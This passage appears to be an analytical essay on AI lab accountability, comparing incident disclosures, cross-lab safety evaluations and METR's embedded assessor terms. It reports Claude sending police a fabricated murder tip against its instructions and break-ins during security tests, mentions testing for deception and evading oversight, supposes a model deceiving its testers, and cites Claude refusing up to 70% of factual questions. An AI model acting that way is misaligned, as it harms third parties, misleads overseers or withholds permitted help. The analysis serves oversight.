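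The same day, police in Philadelphia said that Claude had sent them a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes an AFP report that Claude had instructions never to enter personal data or submit anything destructive. The tip had arrived in July and was marked as spam, which fits Anthropic's claim of minimal impact. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

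The police could make that criticism because they had their own record of what happened and decided to speak. The public has no second account for the agencies that stayed anonymous. Anthropic had also briefed the White House, which could at least ask the agencies for their versions, but an official who hears about a test inside a lab usually has nobody else to ask.

| Disclosure | How late it came | Who outside the company could check it |
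|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's break-ins during security tests | About three months for the earliest of the first three, and eight for the fourth | The victims and METR, and anyone for the Mythos 5 record, which Anthropic released |
| Anthropic's false murder tip | Nearly three months | The Philadelphia police |
| Google's misapplied penalty | Unclear | Other labs, by running a similar experiment |

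An embarrassing disclosure is good evidence of candour only if the company could have stayed silent. By 9 October Anthropic had notified every agency involved, and any of them could have gone to the press. The White House was also starting to require AI companies to report security incidents. The July disclosure is better evidence, because the break-ins were real and the victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed them. But Anthropic accompanied that admission with a favourable comparison to OpenAI and a partial excuse for its models that turned out to be wrong.

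### Rivals and embedded assessors

Outside evaluators can supply some of the criticism that a lab would miss by reasoning in private. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude models to help with misuse.

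Rival labs have the skill to find each other's faults and a commercial reason to look. They also make somewhat different assumptions, as Longino would want. But neither lab examined the other's unreleased models or internal safety decisions, and each knew the other was preparing a report about it, which may have encouraged politeness. Both also had an interest in showing that labs could check each other without a regulator.

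For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

In October METR obtained stronger rights at Anthropic. Six of its staff now have company laptops, desks and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether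 it thinks a redaction is justified, but it may not reveal what was removed.

OpenAI had long invited outside testing of early versions of its models. It says outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception, evading oversight and offensive hacking, among other things. In November 2026, it announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

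| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Company's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cross-evaluation | Each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each lab published its own findings | Each lab controlled its own report |
| METR's report of early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | METR wrote the public report | Companies approved any non-public information |
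| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools, offices and staff | METR publishes, with no veto | Redactions in set categories, which METR can criticise |
| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope for each | Assessors publish independently | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Anthropic's written terms give its assessor more freedom than OpenAI's do. "Confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a company, and a delay can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds in March that a model deceives its testers but delays publication until June at the company's request, the company may have released the model in April. But OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different specialities, so a mistake by one is less likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR does and more limited rights to publish.

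Inside access helps most with evidence that an author has left out, because only someone who has seen that evidence can tell other readers whether it would change the conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic published a long argument that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage. METR reviewed it using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a February 2026 risk report.

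The public still has to trust METR's account of what it saw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has an interest in the subject. Two days before Anthropic's July post, METR also took a useful step towards shared standards by setting out the questions that an outside investigation of a misaligned model should answer and the access it might need.

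Assessors who work inside a lab acquire ties to it. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since auditors generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

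Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto addresses part of the complaint, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Its initial agreement with METR to investigate the break-ins ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

METR seems more independent of AI companies financially than socially. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, so it doesn't need a lab's money to pay salaries. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder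 to meet because METR can't assess Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's cooperation. METR was able to assess models from DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement because anyone can download them.

Embedded assessors are affiliated with the labs they assess, because free computing, privileged access and friendships with colleagues all count as affiliations. That doesn't mean they are biased, but Anthropic itself compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, which is not entirely reassuring. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up, even though they had legal authority, which METR lacks. One of them told him of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

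Regulators commonly rotate examiners to limit this problem, and labs' assessors could do the same. It would also help if a second team that never works inside the lab tested the same models. If the embedded team's risk estimates gradually fell below the second team's, the cause might be better information or growing sympathy for the lab, but readers would know there was a difference to explain.

AISI could be one such team, because its staff work for a government. On 23 October, Anthropic published its assessment of what had gone wrong in AISI's tests alongside an independent report, so readers could compare two accounts of the same behaviour. But a government tester without legal powers needs a lab's consent to examine an unreleased model. A lab can decline, as Anthropic reportedly did in Britain that September.
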